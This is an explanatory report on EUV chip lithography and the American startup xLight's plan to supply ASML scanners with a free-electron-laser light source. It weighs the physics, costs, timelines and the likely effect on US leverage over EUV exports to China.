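# xLight and ASML: what an American EUV light source would mean for US chipmaking and AI compute

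## How EUV lithography works and why ASML is its only supplier

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints chip patterns onto silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of the most advanced processors, including those that train and run artificial intelligence. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines, called scanners. xLight, an American startup, is developing a free-electron laser (FEL) as a new light source for them. In an FEL, electrons from a particle accelerator pass between alternating magnets and emit intense light. Whether this would reduce American dependence on ASML or increase the production of AI chips depends on what the light source does and how much else ASML and its suppliers would still provide.

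### Printing one layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, which a chip factory, or fab, builds one at a time on a silicon wafer. The wafer is a disc, typically 300 millimetres across, that holds many chips. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes the cycle. Equipment deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A scanner then projects the pattern onto the resist. Baking and developing fix the pattern in the resist, reactive gases etch away the excess material, and for some layers the fab fires ions into the silicon to tune its electrical behaviour. The fab then strips off the resist and starts the next layer. Making a finished chip can take up to six months.

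The pattern sits on a mask, a plate that carries an enlarged copy of one layer's circuitry. Optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist. Each exposure covers a rectangular field of 26 by 33 millimetres, and a wafer has the area of about 80 such fields, so a moving stage carries the wafer from field to field until the whole surface is exposed. During each exposure, the mask and the wafer move in sync through a narrow band of light, which is why the machine is called a scanner. Each layer also has to line up with the one below it, and a tiny error in the position of a line's edge can ruin the chip.

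### Why 13.5 nanometres

The smallest feature that a scanner can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the feature size, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can gather and focus, and k₁ is a factor that chipmakers can lower by improving the rest of the process. With k₁ at 0.3, a demanding but realistic value, the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners reach about 43 nanometres, using a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35. Standard EUV scanners, with an NA of 0.33, reach about 12 nanometres, and ASML's newer High NA machines, with an NA of 0.55, reach about 7.

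DUV scanners can print finer patterns than a single exposure allows by splitting a dense layer across several masks and exposures, but each extra step adds cost and another chance of a defect. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a history from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites ASML's estimate that a chip of the 7-nanometre generation takes 9 lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. Chipmakers therefore need EUV at the leading edge more for economic than for physical reasons. DUV machines still print most layers in the world's chips.

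Because EUV light has such a short wavelength, almost everything absorbs it, including air and glass lenses. An EUV scanner therefore works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors built from many thin layers of molybdenum and silicon. Even the mask is a mirror. Each mirror reflects less than 70% of the light, and the source has to make up for the loss. Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* that only about 2% of the light remains after ten reflections.

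### From tin droplet to EUV light

ASML currently makes EUV light with laser-produced plasma (LPP), in which laser pulses turn tin into a hot, electrically charged gas that emits the light. According to Fomenkov and colleagues, who worked on the source at ASML, a generator fires molten tin droplets 20 to 30 micrometres wide through a vacuum vessel at 60 to 120 metres a second. Most accounts give a rate of 50,000 droplets a second, but ASML's *Our business strategy* gives 60,000 for the latest commercial sources.

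Two laser pulses hit each droplet. The droplet is much smaller than the focused main laser beam, so most of a single strong pulse would miss the tin. A weaker pre-pulse first flattens the droplet into a thin disc that fills the beam. An early ASML source without this step converted about 1% of the laser energy into EUV light. The pre-pulse raised that to about 2.5%, and better targets and pulse shapes later raised it above 5%.

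The main pulse comes from a carbon dioxide laser, which usually stands on the floor below the cleanroom. According to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, the pulse vaporises the pancake, heats it to more than 200,000°C and strips up to 13 electrons from each tin atom. The resulting plasma emits a broad spectrum of light, including the required 13.5-nanometre wavelength. Up to about half of the light is captured by a bowl-shaped collector mirror, which has a hole in the middle for the laser beam. The mirror focuses this light through a small opening, called the intermediate focus, into the scanner's optics.

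The plasma also throws tin at the collector mirror. Hydrogen flowing through the vessel slows the fast tin ions, cools the region around the plasma and reacts with tin on the mirror to form stannane (SnH₄), a gas that pumps can remove. Hydrogen also absorbs EUV, and designers typically accept losing up to 20 or 30% of the light. With this protection, a collector now lasts well over a year, according to Bits&Chips.

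An LPP source uses a great deal of electricity. Black, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *FELs and the Future of Lithography*, put the draw at about 1.1 megawatts for 500 watts of EUV light, an efficiency of roughly 0.05%, plus 600 litres of hydrogen a minute. All four work at xLight, which has an interest in making LPP look wasteful. van Gerven (2025), in *Shining brighter*, reported an estimate by the consultancy TechInsights that one EUV scanner uses up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of just under 1.2 megawatts. Because that is an upper figure for a whole scanner, it supports the scale of xLight's number but not its exact value.

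### Source power, dose and throughput

Source power is the usable EUV light, in watts, that a source delivers to the scanner. Dose is the light energy per unit area that a wafer needs for a pattern to print reliably, usually given in millijoules per square centimetre. Throughput is the number of wafer exposures a scanner completes per hour. One wafer exposure means exposing every field on one wafer for one layer.

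A more powerful source delivers the required dose of light sooner, but it doesn't shorten overhead such as stepping between fields. Fomenkov and colleagues needed a source of more than 200 watts to meet a target of 100 wafers an hour with the light on 60% of the time. At that rate, each wafer takes 36 seconds, about 22 for exposure and 14 for overhead. If the source power doubles, exposure falls to 11 seconds and throughput rises only 43%, to about 143 wafers an hour. If the dose also doubles, exposure takes 22 seconds again and throughput returns to 100.

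ASML's upgrades show the same pattern. When it raised throughput on its current standard EUV model to 220 wafers an hour, it added faster wafer stages and a new wafer handler as well as a brighter source. ASML plans to increase source power by two-thirds, from 600 to 1,000 watts, and heise online's *EUV Lithography* puts the expected gain in wafer output at around 50%.

Doses, meanwhile, tend to rise. Hosler (2024), in *Brighter, Sustainable Light Sources for Moore's Law*, points out that smaller features and smoother edges need more energy per unit area, so source power has to grow just to keep throughput where it is. Part of the reason is that light arrives in discrete photons. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of one at 193 nanometres, so the same dose contains 14 times fewer of them. At 20 millijoules per square centimetre, only about 14 photons land on each square nanometre,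 and chance variation in that number leaves ragged lines and missing contacts. Black and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb for resists:

Blur³ × (line-edge roughness)² × dose ≈ constant

With blur fixed, halving the roughness takes four times the dose. A fab can therefore use a brighter source to process wafers faster or to reduce roughness. The extra light used to reduce roughness doesn't increase wafer output, but it may increase the number of working chips on each wafer.

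### Who makes which part

ASML describes itself as the world's only manufacturer of EUV lithography systems, but it buys most of the machine from other companies. About 80% of its materials, by cost, come from suppliers. The table is based on VerWey's list of suppliers and ASML's account of its work.

| Part | Main suppliers | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall design, integration, control software | ASML (Netherlands) | Rest of the scanner |
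| Mirrors | Zeiss (Germany) | Rest of the scanner |
| Wafer handling | VDL (Netherlands), Berliner Glas (Germany, owned by ASML) | Rest of the scanner |
| Drive laser | TRUMPF (Germany), Cymer (US, owned by ASML) | Light source |
| Source vessel | VDL (Netherlands) | Light source |
| Plasma source technology | ASML in San Diego, formerly Cymer | Light source |

ASML makes these parts work together at speed, which a rival with a good source and good mirrors would still have to learn to do. This involves stages that move quickly and stop in exactly the right place, and software that measures and corrects errors while the machine runs. ASML says its scanners could not print the smallest features without that software.

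The mirrors are just as hard to replace. Zeiss supplies all the optics for ASML's EUV machines, and ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* dates their partnership to the late 1980s. James (2026) reported in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* that Zeiss's capacity limits how many scanners ASML can deliver.

An American company, Cymer, developed the light source. Two college friends, Robert Akins and Richard Sandstrom, founded it in San Diego in 1986 to develop lasers for lithography, according to ASML's *Cymer*. Cymer later proposed using lasers to make EUV light. *ASML Selects Cymer for EUV Light Source* records that ASML agreed to buy a series of tin-droplet sources, with the first due in 2008. Laser Focus World reported the first shipment in 2009, in *Cymer and ASML ship first EUV source that could extend Moore's law*. The light was far too weak, at one watt in ASML's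 first prototype scanner in 2010.

According to VerWey, the light source was the last big technical obstacle, and in late 2012 ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer to speed up its development. The deal closed in 2013. *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* (Wolff Zatezalo, 2021) reports that the engineers in San Diego were stuck at 80 watts for a while, until work on isolating the laser from unwanted feedback got them to 160 and then past 200. In 2018, nine years after Cymer shipped its first source, they reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour and for volume production.

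ASML still develops and builds EUV light sources in California, so the United States already has a plant that makes them, though a Dutch company owns it. ASML's *San Diego at a glance* lists both the research and the factory there, while the Cymer name now covers only the DUV source business.

### Why Nikon and Canon dropped out

Canon and Nikon, Japan's two lithography companies, led worldwide sales in the mid-1990s, and both worked on EUV. VerWey's history gives several reasons why neither sells an EUV scanner today. One is that both first invested in other technologies. Canon tried X-ray lithography, which it gave up in 2001, and Nikon tried projecting patterns with electrons, which it gave up in 2005. Another is that a consortium led by Intel funded much of the early EUV research, which took place in American national laboratories, and the US government would not let the consortium license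 the results to Japanese toolmakers. ASML was allowed to join the consortium in 1999. The consortium's former head later blamed the ban for the lack of competition in EUV.

The ban can't fully explain why ASML is the only supplier, since Nikon kept working on EUV for years after it. Canon gave up in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, because development had become too expensive. ASML ran short of cash too, but in 2012 its main customers gave it money in exchange for shares: $4 billion from Intel and $1 billion each from Samsung and TSMC. No American company was left to compete, because ASML had bought the last US maker of lithography tools, SVG Lithography, in 2001.

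Nikon and Canon still sell DUV scanners. Canon has also turned to nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it (Fortune, 2024). *Nanoimprint lithography won't compete with EUV anytime soon* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found several problems, with no clear solution, that keep nanoimprint from being used for leading-edge chips.

xLight is not trying to build a rival scanner. Its FEL would take the place of the tin droplets, the drive laser, the source vessel and the collector, and would send its light into machines that ASML makes. Black and colleagues describe one accelerator supplying 2,000 watts to each of eight High NA scanners, where ASML today gives every scanner a source of its own, as van Gerven (2025), in *XLight secures $40M to develop EUV light source*, notes. A fab that bought its light from xLight would still have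 to buy the scanner from ASML, with Zeiss's mirrors and ASML's stages and software inside it.

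## xLight's Albany prototype compared with ASML's own light source

xLight plans to connect its first FEL to an ASML scanner at the Albany Nanotech Complex, a research centre in New York State, in 2028. By about 2030, ASML expects its customers to have scanners with a much stronger LPP source than today's. xLight therefore has to beat the source that ASML will have by then. It also has to show that a particle accelerator can run as dependably as a chip factory needs.

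### How a free-electron laser makes EUV light

An FEL starts with an injector, which releases electrons in short, dense bunches. An accelerator then brings them close to the speed of light. Microwaves fill its row of metal cavities, and each bunch arrives when the electric field will push it forward. xLight's design uses niobium cavities, which become superconducting when very cold and so waste little microwave energy.

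Next, the bunches fly through an undulator, a long row of magnets with alternating poles that make the electrons wiggle from side to side. Electrons give off light whenever they change direction. The light travels straight ahead while the electrons weave, so it gradually pulls in front of them. At one particular wavelength, it gains exactly one wavelength for every wiggle and stays in step with the electrons. The FEL amplifies that wavelength and very little else. Black and colleagues give the formula:

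λ = (λu / 2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and λu is the distance over which the magnet pattern repeats. γ is an electron's total energy divided by its energy at rest, and K measures how strongly the magnets deflect it. The factor 2γ² comes from relativity. In the electron's frame of reference, the magnet spacing is γ times shorter. Because the electron is moving toward the observer as it emits light, the observed wavelength is shorter by a further factor of about 2γ.

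As an example, take magnets that repeat every 3 centimetres, with K = 1. The second bracket is then 1.5, and light of 13.5 nanometres needs

γ² = (0.03 × 1.5) / (2 × 13.5 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 1.67 million

This makes γ about 1,290. An electron's rest energy is 0.511 million electronvolts (MeV), so the accelerator must bring each electron to about 660 MeV. Raising the energy shortens the wavelength, and the same magnets would produce 4.5-nanometre light at about 1,140 MeV.

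The electrons in a bunch start out at random positions, so their light waves are out of step and add up weakly. But the light gives some electrons a little energy and takes some from others. Those that gain energy catch up with those that lose it, until the bunch separates into thin slices one wavelength apart. Electrons in these slices, called microbunches, radiate in step, and the power grows with the square of their number. Stronger light bunches the electrons more tightly, so the power climbs exponentially along the undulator until the electrons' energies differ too much and the slices blur.

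The electrons leave the undulator with almost all of their energy. An energy-recovery accelerator sends them around a loop and back through the cavities half a cycle out of step, so the field slows them down and transfers their energy to the next bunches. xLight's low power consumption depends on recovering this energy. If the electrons turned a thousandth of their energy into EUV light, the beam would have to carry 16 megawatts to supply eight scanners with 2,000 watts each. That is four times the electricity that xLight expects the whole facility to use.

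One accelerator can make far more light than one scanner needs, and it costs too much to serve only one. To supply more scanners, engineers can split the electron beam among several undulators or split the light it produces. Hosler says research accelerators have done both. *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL*, a set of workshop slides by xLight's chief executive, Nicholas Kelez, puts the machine in an underground vault. Mirrors would carry the light through a switchyard and up into the level below the cleanroom.

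### What xLight promises

The facility that Black and colleagues describe would supply eight scanners with 2,000 watts of light each and draw 4 megawatts of electricity. Eight 500-watt LPP sources together draw 8.8 megawatts, so the FEL would give four times the light for less than half the electricity. These are design figures. In May 2026 Nguyen, one of the same xLight engineers, was still presenting simulations and conceptual analyses in *Free-Electron Lasers for Large-Scale EUV Lithography*.

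The fourfold lead also depends on the 500-watt baseline. ASML's strongest commercial source now produces 600 watts, which cuts the lead to a little over threefold, and a 1,000-watt source would cut it to twofold. A chart in Kelez's slides compares ASML's source in 2031 with three generations of xLight's, at 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 3,000 watts, apparently in that order. If so, xLight's first generation would be only 50% more powerful than ASML's 2031 source.

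The number of scanners per FEL also varies. Black and colleagues used eight, and Kelez's slides show ten (six standard and four High NA). xLight (2026) said up to 16 in a June statement, while van Gerven (2025) reported 20 or more in *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*. Connecting more scanners to one accelerator reduces each scanner's share of its cost, but an accelerator failure then stops more of them.

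### Funding and schedule

On 1 December 2025, the US Department of Commerce announced a non-binding letter of intent to give xLight up to $150 million under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. According to NIST, the standards institute that handles the award, the department would receive $150 million of equity in return. NIST announced the final award of $150 million on 2 June 2026 in *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026), which does not mention the equity. The money is for building and demonstrating the prototype, which xLight plans to use at Albany from 2028, on current EUV scanners and for research at shorter wavelengths.

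xLight had raised $40 million from investors in July 2025, as *xLight lands $40M for novel EUV source* (2025) reported. In June 2026 Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, citing The Information, reported that the company was in talks to raise another $350 million. The investment firms Boardman Bay Capital Management and Bain Capital were lining up to lead the round. A Chinese item from the same week, DoNews' *xLight获1.5亿美元C轮融资推进EUV自由电子激光器研发* (2026), reported a completed "Series C" round of $150 million. DoNews labels the item as machine-generated, and the amount matches the federal award, so it is probably a mix-up.

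Kelez's roadmap runs from 2025 to 2030. It schedules installation, commissioning and connection to a fab after the prototype, followed by three production systems. It also marks first light and the first finished wafer. xLight had not announced first light by early December 2026. The abstract of *Utility Scale Light* (Kelez, 2026), an October conference talk, describes the concept and gives no new milestone.

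### ASML's 1,000-watt source

ASML first ran a 1,000-watt LPP source in April 2025 and publicised it in February 2026. The biggest change was raising the droplet rate to 100,000 a second. ASML also used a stronger laser and shaped each droplet with two small pulses instead of one. Michael Purvis, who leads the technical work on the source, said it produces 1,000 watts under the conditions a customer would impose, according to *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CGTN. ASML expects scanners to process about 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade, up from 220. Purvis also saw a "reasonably clear path" to 1,500 watts and no fundamental barrier to 2,000.

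These are also company claims, but ASML has a working source and a long record of improving it. An ASML spokesperson said in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) that no obstacles remained to turning the demonstration into a product. In its own account, ASML is more cautious about timing and says a commercial version will take "some time".

ASML sees no need for an FEL. It considers LPP better on cost and performance, and it told van Gerven in December 2025 that above 1,000 watts other factors, such as stage acceleration and resist sensitivity, would limit throughput. In August 2026, Elon Musk voiced support for FELs in connection with Terafab, his planned chip factory, according to TrendForce's *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab* (2026). A month later, *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026) reported that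 ASML was staying with LPP.

### How much light a scanner can use

ASML's point about the stages follows from how a scanner sets the dose, which depends on how bright its band of light is and how fast the wafer crosses it. At the same dose, twice the light is useful only if the wafer and mask move twice as fast, and they must then stop and reverse more sharply at the end of each field. Kelez's own chart of productivity against source power carries the label "Requires Upgrade", which suggests that existing scanners could not use all of xLight's light without changes.

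The point about resist is weaker. A less sensitive resist needs a higher dose, which a stronger source can supply. If the dose doubles, a scanner with a 1,000-watt source has to move the wafer at half the speed, unless the source is raised to 2,000 watts. With that much power, the scanner can keep its speed without faster stages. xLight expects doses to keep rising, as they have so far. But if ASML reaches 1,500 or 2,000 watts with LPP, it can meet the same need without an accelerator. Kelez's chart shows ASML still at 1,000 watts in 2031, so xLight's lead depends on ASML staying at that level for a while.

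A more powerful light source also heats the optics more. If 2,000 watts reached the scanner's first mirror, it would absorb at least 600. xLight argues that its light would heat the optics less, watt for watt, because nearly all of it falls within the narrow band the mirrors reflect. That would help, but ASML and Zeiss would still have to make sure the mirrors keep their shape under the higher heat load.

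xLight's second argument is that its light is polarised, meaning that the waves all vibrate in the same direction. In High NA scanners, light reaches the wafer at steep angles, and unpolarised light then loses contrast. Kelez's slides project that polarisation could shrink the smallest printable feature from 9.5 to 6.8 nanometres. At an NA of 0.55, this means lowering k₁ from about 0.39 to 0.28. The gain looks large partly because the starting point is generous, since a k₁ of 0.3 is already realistic with a well-tuned process. The light would also have to keep the right polarisation all the way through optics that Zeiss makes. Still, polarisation would be a real advantage, and one that doesn't depend on how many watts ASML reaches.

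The third argument is that an FEL could move to shorter wavelengths more easily. Tin plasma suits 13.5 nanometres, and at 6.7 ASML would have to replace the tin with another element, most likely gadolinium, whereas an FEL only needs a different electron energy or magnet setting. However, today's scanner mirrors reflect a narrow band around 13.5 nanometres, so a move to 6.7 or 4.5 would need new mirrors and, in effect, a new scanner. The Albany prototype could still help researchers develop resists and optics for these wavelengths.

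xLight also promises lower running costs, because an FEL uses no tin and has no collector mirror to replace. The electricity saving is real but modest. The difference between 8.8 and 4 megawatts comes to about 42 gigawatt-hours a year, worth about $4 million at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Shared among eight scanners that cost more than $200 million each, this would do little to pay for an accelerator.

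The larger savings depend on output. xLight's *Building The World's Most Powerful Lasers* puts EUV at 40% of the cost of a wafer and claims xLight can halve that, which would make the wafer 20% cheaper. Much of EUV's cost is the scanner, and a new source can reduce that cost per chip only by getting more good chips out of each machine. The claimed saving was larger in April 2025, when Pat Gelsinger, the former Intel chief executive who now chairs xLight's board, wrote of a 50% cut in wafer cost, according to van Gerven's *Ousted Intel CEO Gelsinger joins alternative EUV source technology developer* (2025).

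### Why chipmakers turned FELs down before

xLight isn't the first to propose this. Around 2013, when LPP was still too weak for volume production, several groups studied FELs as a way out. They included ASML, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, Japan's accelerator laboratory KEK, and a group of American national laboratories working with the company RadiaBeam. SPIE's *Extending extreme-UV lithography technology* describes designs that would give each scanner 500 to 1,000 watts at a time when LPP was aiming for 250. ASML decided against the idea. Its study did lead to a method for making medical isotopes without a nuclear reactor, but the company that was to industrialise it later gave up, as Bits&Chips' *ASML's medical-isotope brainchild doesn't make it to the finish line* reported.

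Hosler, who favours FELs, explains why the industry judged them too risky. Fabs expand by adding self-contained machines, and they like to develop a process on the same equipment they will later use in production. With an FEL, a fab would have to build a large shared facility before it could expose any wafers. When the studies began, nobody knew whether EUV would work in volume production. TSMC settled that question in 2019 by putting EUV into production with LPP sources, which removed one of the risks of building an FEL but also the most urgent reason to want one.

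Reliability is the harder problem, because a shared accelerator that fails stops every scanner connected to it, while a failed LPP source stops only one. Hosler estimates that a fab making 100,000 advanced wafers a month earns up to $3 million an hour. If one FEL supplied all of that fab's EUV light, each 1% of lost running time would put about $260 million of revenue a year at risk.

GlobalFoundries' answer was to build two accelerators in separate vaults, so engineers could repair one while the other ran. If each worked 95% of the time and they failed independently, at least one would be working 99.75% of the time. But the second machine adds a great deal of cost and doesn't help if the fault is in something they share, such as the power supply or the mirrors that carry the light to the fab.

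Those mirrors also pose a risk. If one beam serves eight scanners, the first mirror may have to handle all 16 kilowatts, in a narrow beam of very short pulses, for months without losing its shape or coating. The system must also divide the light evenly and hold each scanner's dose steady, even when a neighbouring scanner shuts down. Existing FELs have demonstrated parts of this. The one closest to the required power, according to Hosler, was the IR Demo, an American military research project. It reached tens of kilowatts and a single operator could start and run it, but it made infrared light, which ordinary mirrors handle easily. No FEL has yet supplied EUV light to scanners in a working fab.

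The cost of a full system is also uncertain. The federal award, the July 2025 round and the reported $350 million would total $540 million before xLight has sold a commercial system. Much of that would go into development, so the total is a poor guide to the price of later machines. A fab would also have to pay for a vault, a cooling plant and perhaps a second accelerator.

### From first light to production

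xLight's dates refer to quite different achievements:

| Milestone | What has to happen | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First light | The Albany FEL produces EUV light | By 2028 | Implied by xLight's plan |
| First wafer | An ASML scanner prints a wafer with that light | 2028 | xLight target |
| Qualified production | A chipmaker approves the source for chips it sells | 2029 | xLight target for its first commercial system |
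| Fleet-wide use | FELs supply many scanners at several fabs | None | No announced target |

First light by 2028 is ambitious but possible. The IR Demo took three years to build and bring to its target, whereas the LCLS, an X-ray FEL in California on which Kelez was chief engineer, took 11 years from design study to first light. The first wafer also requires ASML's cooperation. In *Pat Gelsinger wants to save Moore's Law* (2025), Kelez described working "very closely" with ASML on connecting xLight's light source to ASML's scanners. Van Gerven described ASML's help as basic support. In August 2026, xLight was still hoping for a deal with ASML (Liang, 2026, *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*).

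Production in 2029, a date also given in heise's *Pat Gelsinger wants to save Moore's Law with new lasers*, is much harder to believe. xLight would have about a year to turn a research prototype into a machine that a fab can depend on around the clock. ASML's LPP source took nine years to go from first shipment to volume production. Even now, with its own scanners and customers, ASML is allowing about five years between its 1,000-watt demonstration and the throughput it promises. At that pace, a first wafer in 2028 would lead to qualified production around 2033. Gelsinger said in December 2025 that no chipmaker had yet committed to buying the system.

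Fleet-wide use would take longer still, because each site needs its own accelerator and building. Hosler expects that if the industry adopts FELs, it will need five or more new accelerators a year. Kelez's roadmap has three production systems under way by 2030, enough for 48 scanners if each system feeds the full 16.

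## Dependence on ASML and control of EUV exports to China

ASML has never sold an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer. The Dutch government has blocked such sales since 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration. An American light source would give Washington more power over who gets EUV only if chipmakers could not do without it, and only where Washington doesn't already have that power.

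### How the controls work

ASML needs a licence to ship an EUV scanner outside the European Union. The scanners are on the EU's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the Dutch government decides on each application. It also keeps a national list of chipmaking equipment that the EU list leaves out. The original order, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), covers EUV pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off a mask, and specially designed parts for the listed equipment. The government added older DUV scanners in September 2024, and Staatscourant (2025) contains a further revision from that November. Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that the government judges applications case by case and that the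 measure is not a ban. EUV exports are also licensed case by case rather than banned, so a future Dutch government could approve a sale to China without changing the law.

The United States has two legal tools for controlling exports of machines made abroad. One, the de minimis rule, covers a foreign product if controlled American parts and software make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25% for goods going to China. That share would be $50 million for a $200 million scanner, but for some chipmaking equipment the threshold is zero.

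The foreign direct product rule covers goods made with American technology, even if they contain no American parts. It can apply when a foreign factory uses essential equipment made with specified American technology. Regulations from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security count even testing equipment as essential. Each version of the rule also specifies destinations or customers. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created new versions for chipmaking equipment bound for China, but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that the US government expected to run their own controls.

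The US government has already used the de minimis rule against ASML. In 2023 it set the threshold at zero for certain DUV scanners bound for advanced Chinese fabs, unless the exporting country controlled those machines itself. ASML then had to apply to the US government for licences to export two older models. The Dutch government regained authority over those licences in September 2024 by adopting the American restriction and adding the two models to its own export control list. ASML could then apply to the Dutch government instead, as the company explained in Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands expands chip equipment controls, ASML expects no impact* (2024).

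### The dispute in 2026

The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would write that kind of pressure into law. It would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Commerce has set such controls by regulation since 2022 and can relax them the same way, but only Congress could undo controls set by statute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

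The bill mainly targets DUV. It kept a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion DUV scanners even after its sponsors scaled it back, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. The bill also targets servicing. American toolmakers may not service restricted equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, which ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls a major gap.

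On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that negotiators had softened the servicing clause from an outright ban to a requirement that ASML get US permission. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

The Dutch government objects above all to the bill's reach beyond American borders. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). If the bill passes, the government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a report in the Chinese state-run Global Times that cites Reuters. The Dutch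 parliament has also written to Congress, warning that the restrictions could damage the technological lead they are meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from nearly a third in 2025, with none of that coming from EUV. The two governments disagree over sales of DUV scanners, which could not use the 13.5-nanometre light from xLight's FEL. Withholding the light source would therefore give Washington no leverage over those sales.

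The one dispute about EUV itself arose in June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV scanner might be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV scanner, or any part specially designed for one, to China. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that officials had made no evidence public. ASML's denial is convincing for a working scanner, because the machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing. Individual parts would be easier to move unnoticed, but there is no public evidence that any reached China either.

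### The case for leverage

When Lutnick announced the planned xLight award in December 2025, he complained that America had "ceded the frontier of advanced lithography to others". He promised secure supply chains in the NIST announcement, and Kelez spoke of restoring American leadership in chipmaking. Neither described a plan to use the light source in export controls. The argument that it would give Washington leverage depends on what the technology might become. If FELs make better chips at lower cost, fabs around the world will want them, and Washington could then decide who gets the lasers and spare parts.

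The federal stake in xLight fits a wider policy, and van Gerven compares it with the government's investments in Intel and the rare-earth mining company MP Materials. The terms announced in December could make the government xLight's largest shareholder, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives* (Bowden, 2025).

The US government can restrict what any American company ships to China, whether or not it owns a stake, and it can block a foreign takeover on national security grounds. A large stake in xLight would also give it influence inside the company, which it could use to oppose a sale like Cymer's to ASML. But the government would then have a financial interest in xLight's sales, which could make it reluctant to restrict them. A foreign chipmaker might also reasonably see a supplier part-owned by the US government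 as a political risk.

### What losing the light source would cost a fab

How much leverage xLight could provide depends on what a fab would do if Washington refused to let it have an FEL.

Every production EUV scanner uses ASML's LPP source today, and probably will into the early 2030s. A fab denied an FEL would lose nothing it was using, so threatening to withhold one gives no leverage. A successful prototype in Albany would not change this, because no factory would depend on a research machine.

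If FELs reach production, some fabs may use them while others stay with LPP. A fab refused an FEL could then still make advanced chips with LPP, though it might have higher running costs or produce fewer wafers an hour. The threat of refusal would therefore give some leverage in a negotiation. It would give more leverage over a fab already running on an FEL than over one still being planned, because the running fab would have to find room for LPP sources and refit its scanners. The leverage would shrink as ASML narrowed its remaining gap in source power.

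Washington would hold a new chokepoint only if new fabs were designed around FELs and had no workable alternative. Such dependence could arise if future processes need doses that LPP cannot supply at a reasonable speed, or if the industry moves to a shorter wavelength that only accelerators can deliver at high power. Qualified production is unlikely much before 2033, so this dependence could hardly arise before the second half of the 2030s.

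Even then, a fab would need a Dutch scanner with German mirrors as well as the American light source. Washington could block a project that The Hague had approved, but it could not equip a fab that The Hague or ASML had turned down. The Dutch already refuse to export EUV machines to China, so an American veto would change nothing there unless Dutch policy changed. American control of the light source would therefore serve mainly as insurance against a future Dutch government allowing those exports, or as leverage over fabs in allied countries.

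### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection is that the United States already has this leverage. ASML develops and builds EUV sources in San Diego, and the US can extend its export rules to the finished machine because it uses American parts and technology. Bits&Chips' *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, threatened unilateral action if allies did not cooperate. A Dutch company can move its work out of California over time, and an American owner would be less likely to, as supporters of xLight could point out. But ASML would need many years to rebuild its source business elsewhere, and xLight would need many years to replace it.

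Switching to an FEL could even weaken US control over exports of the scanner. If a fab bought its light from xLight, ASML would deliver the scanner without the light source from San Diego, so the machine would have less American content under the de minimis rule. The US might still be able to control the scanner through the direct product rule, but the Dutch are resisting that kind of extraterritorial control.

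xLight also needs ASML's help, because the scanner's software has to control the dose from the FEL and ASML knows that software best. ASML has offered little so far, but its customers could change its mind. If Intel or TSMC insisted on an FEL, ASML would have a strong commercial reason to cooperate. Washington could press ASML as well, although a source that reaches the market only under American pressure would hardly reassure foreign buyers.

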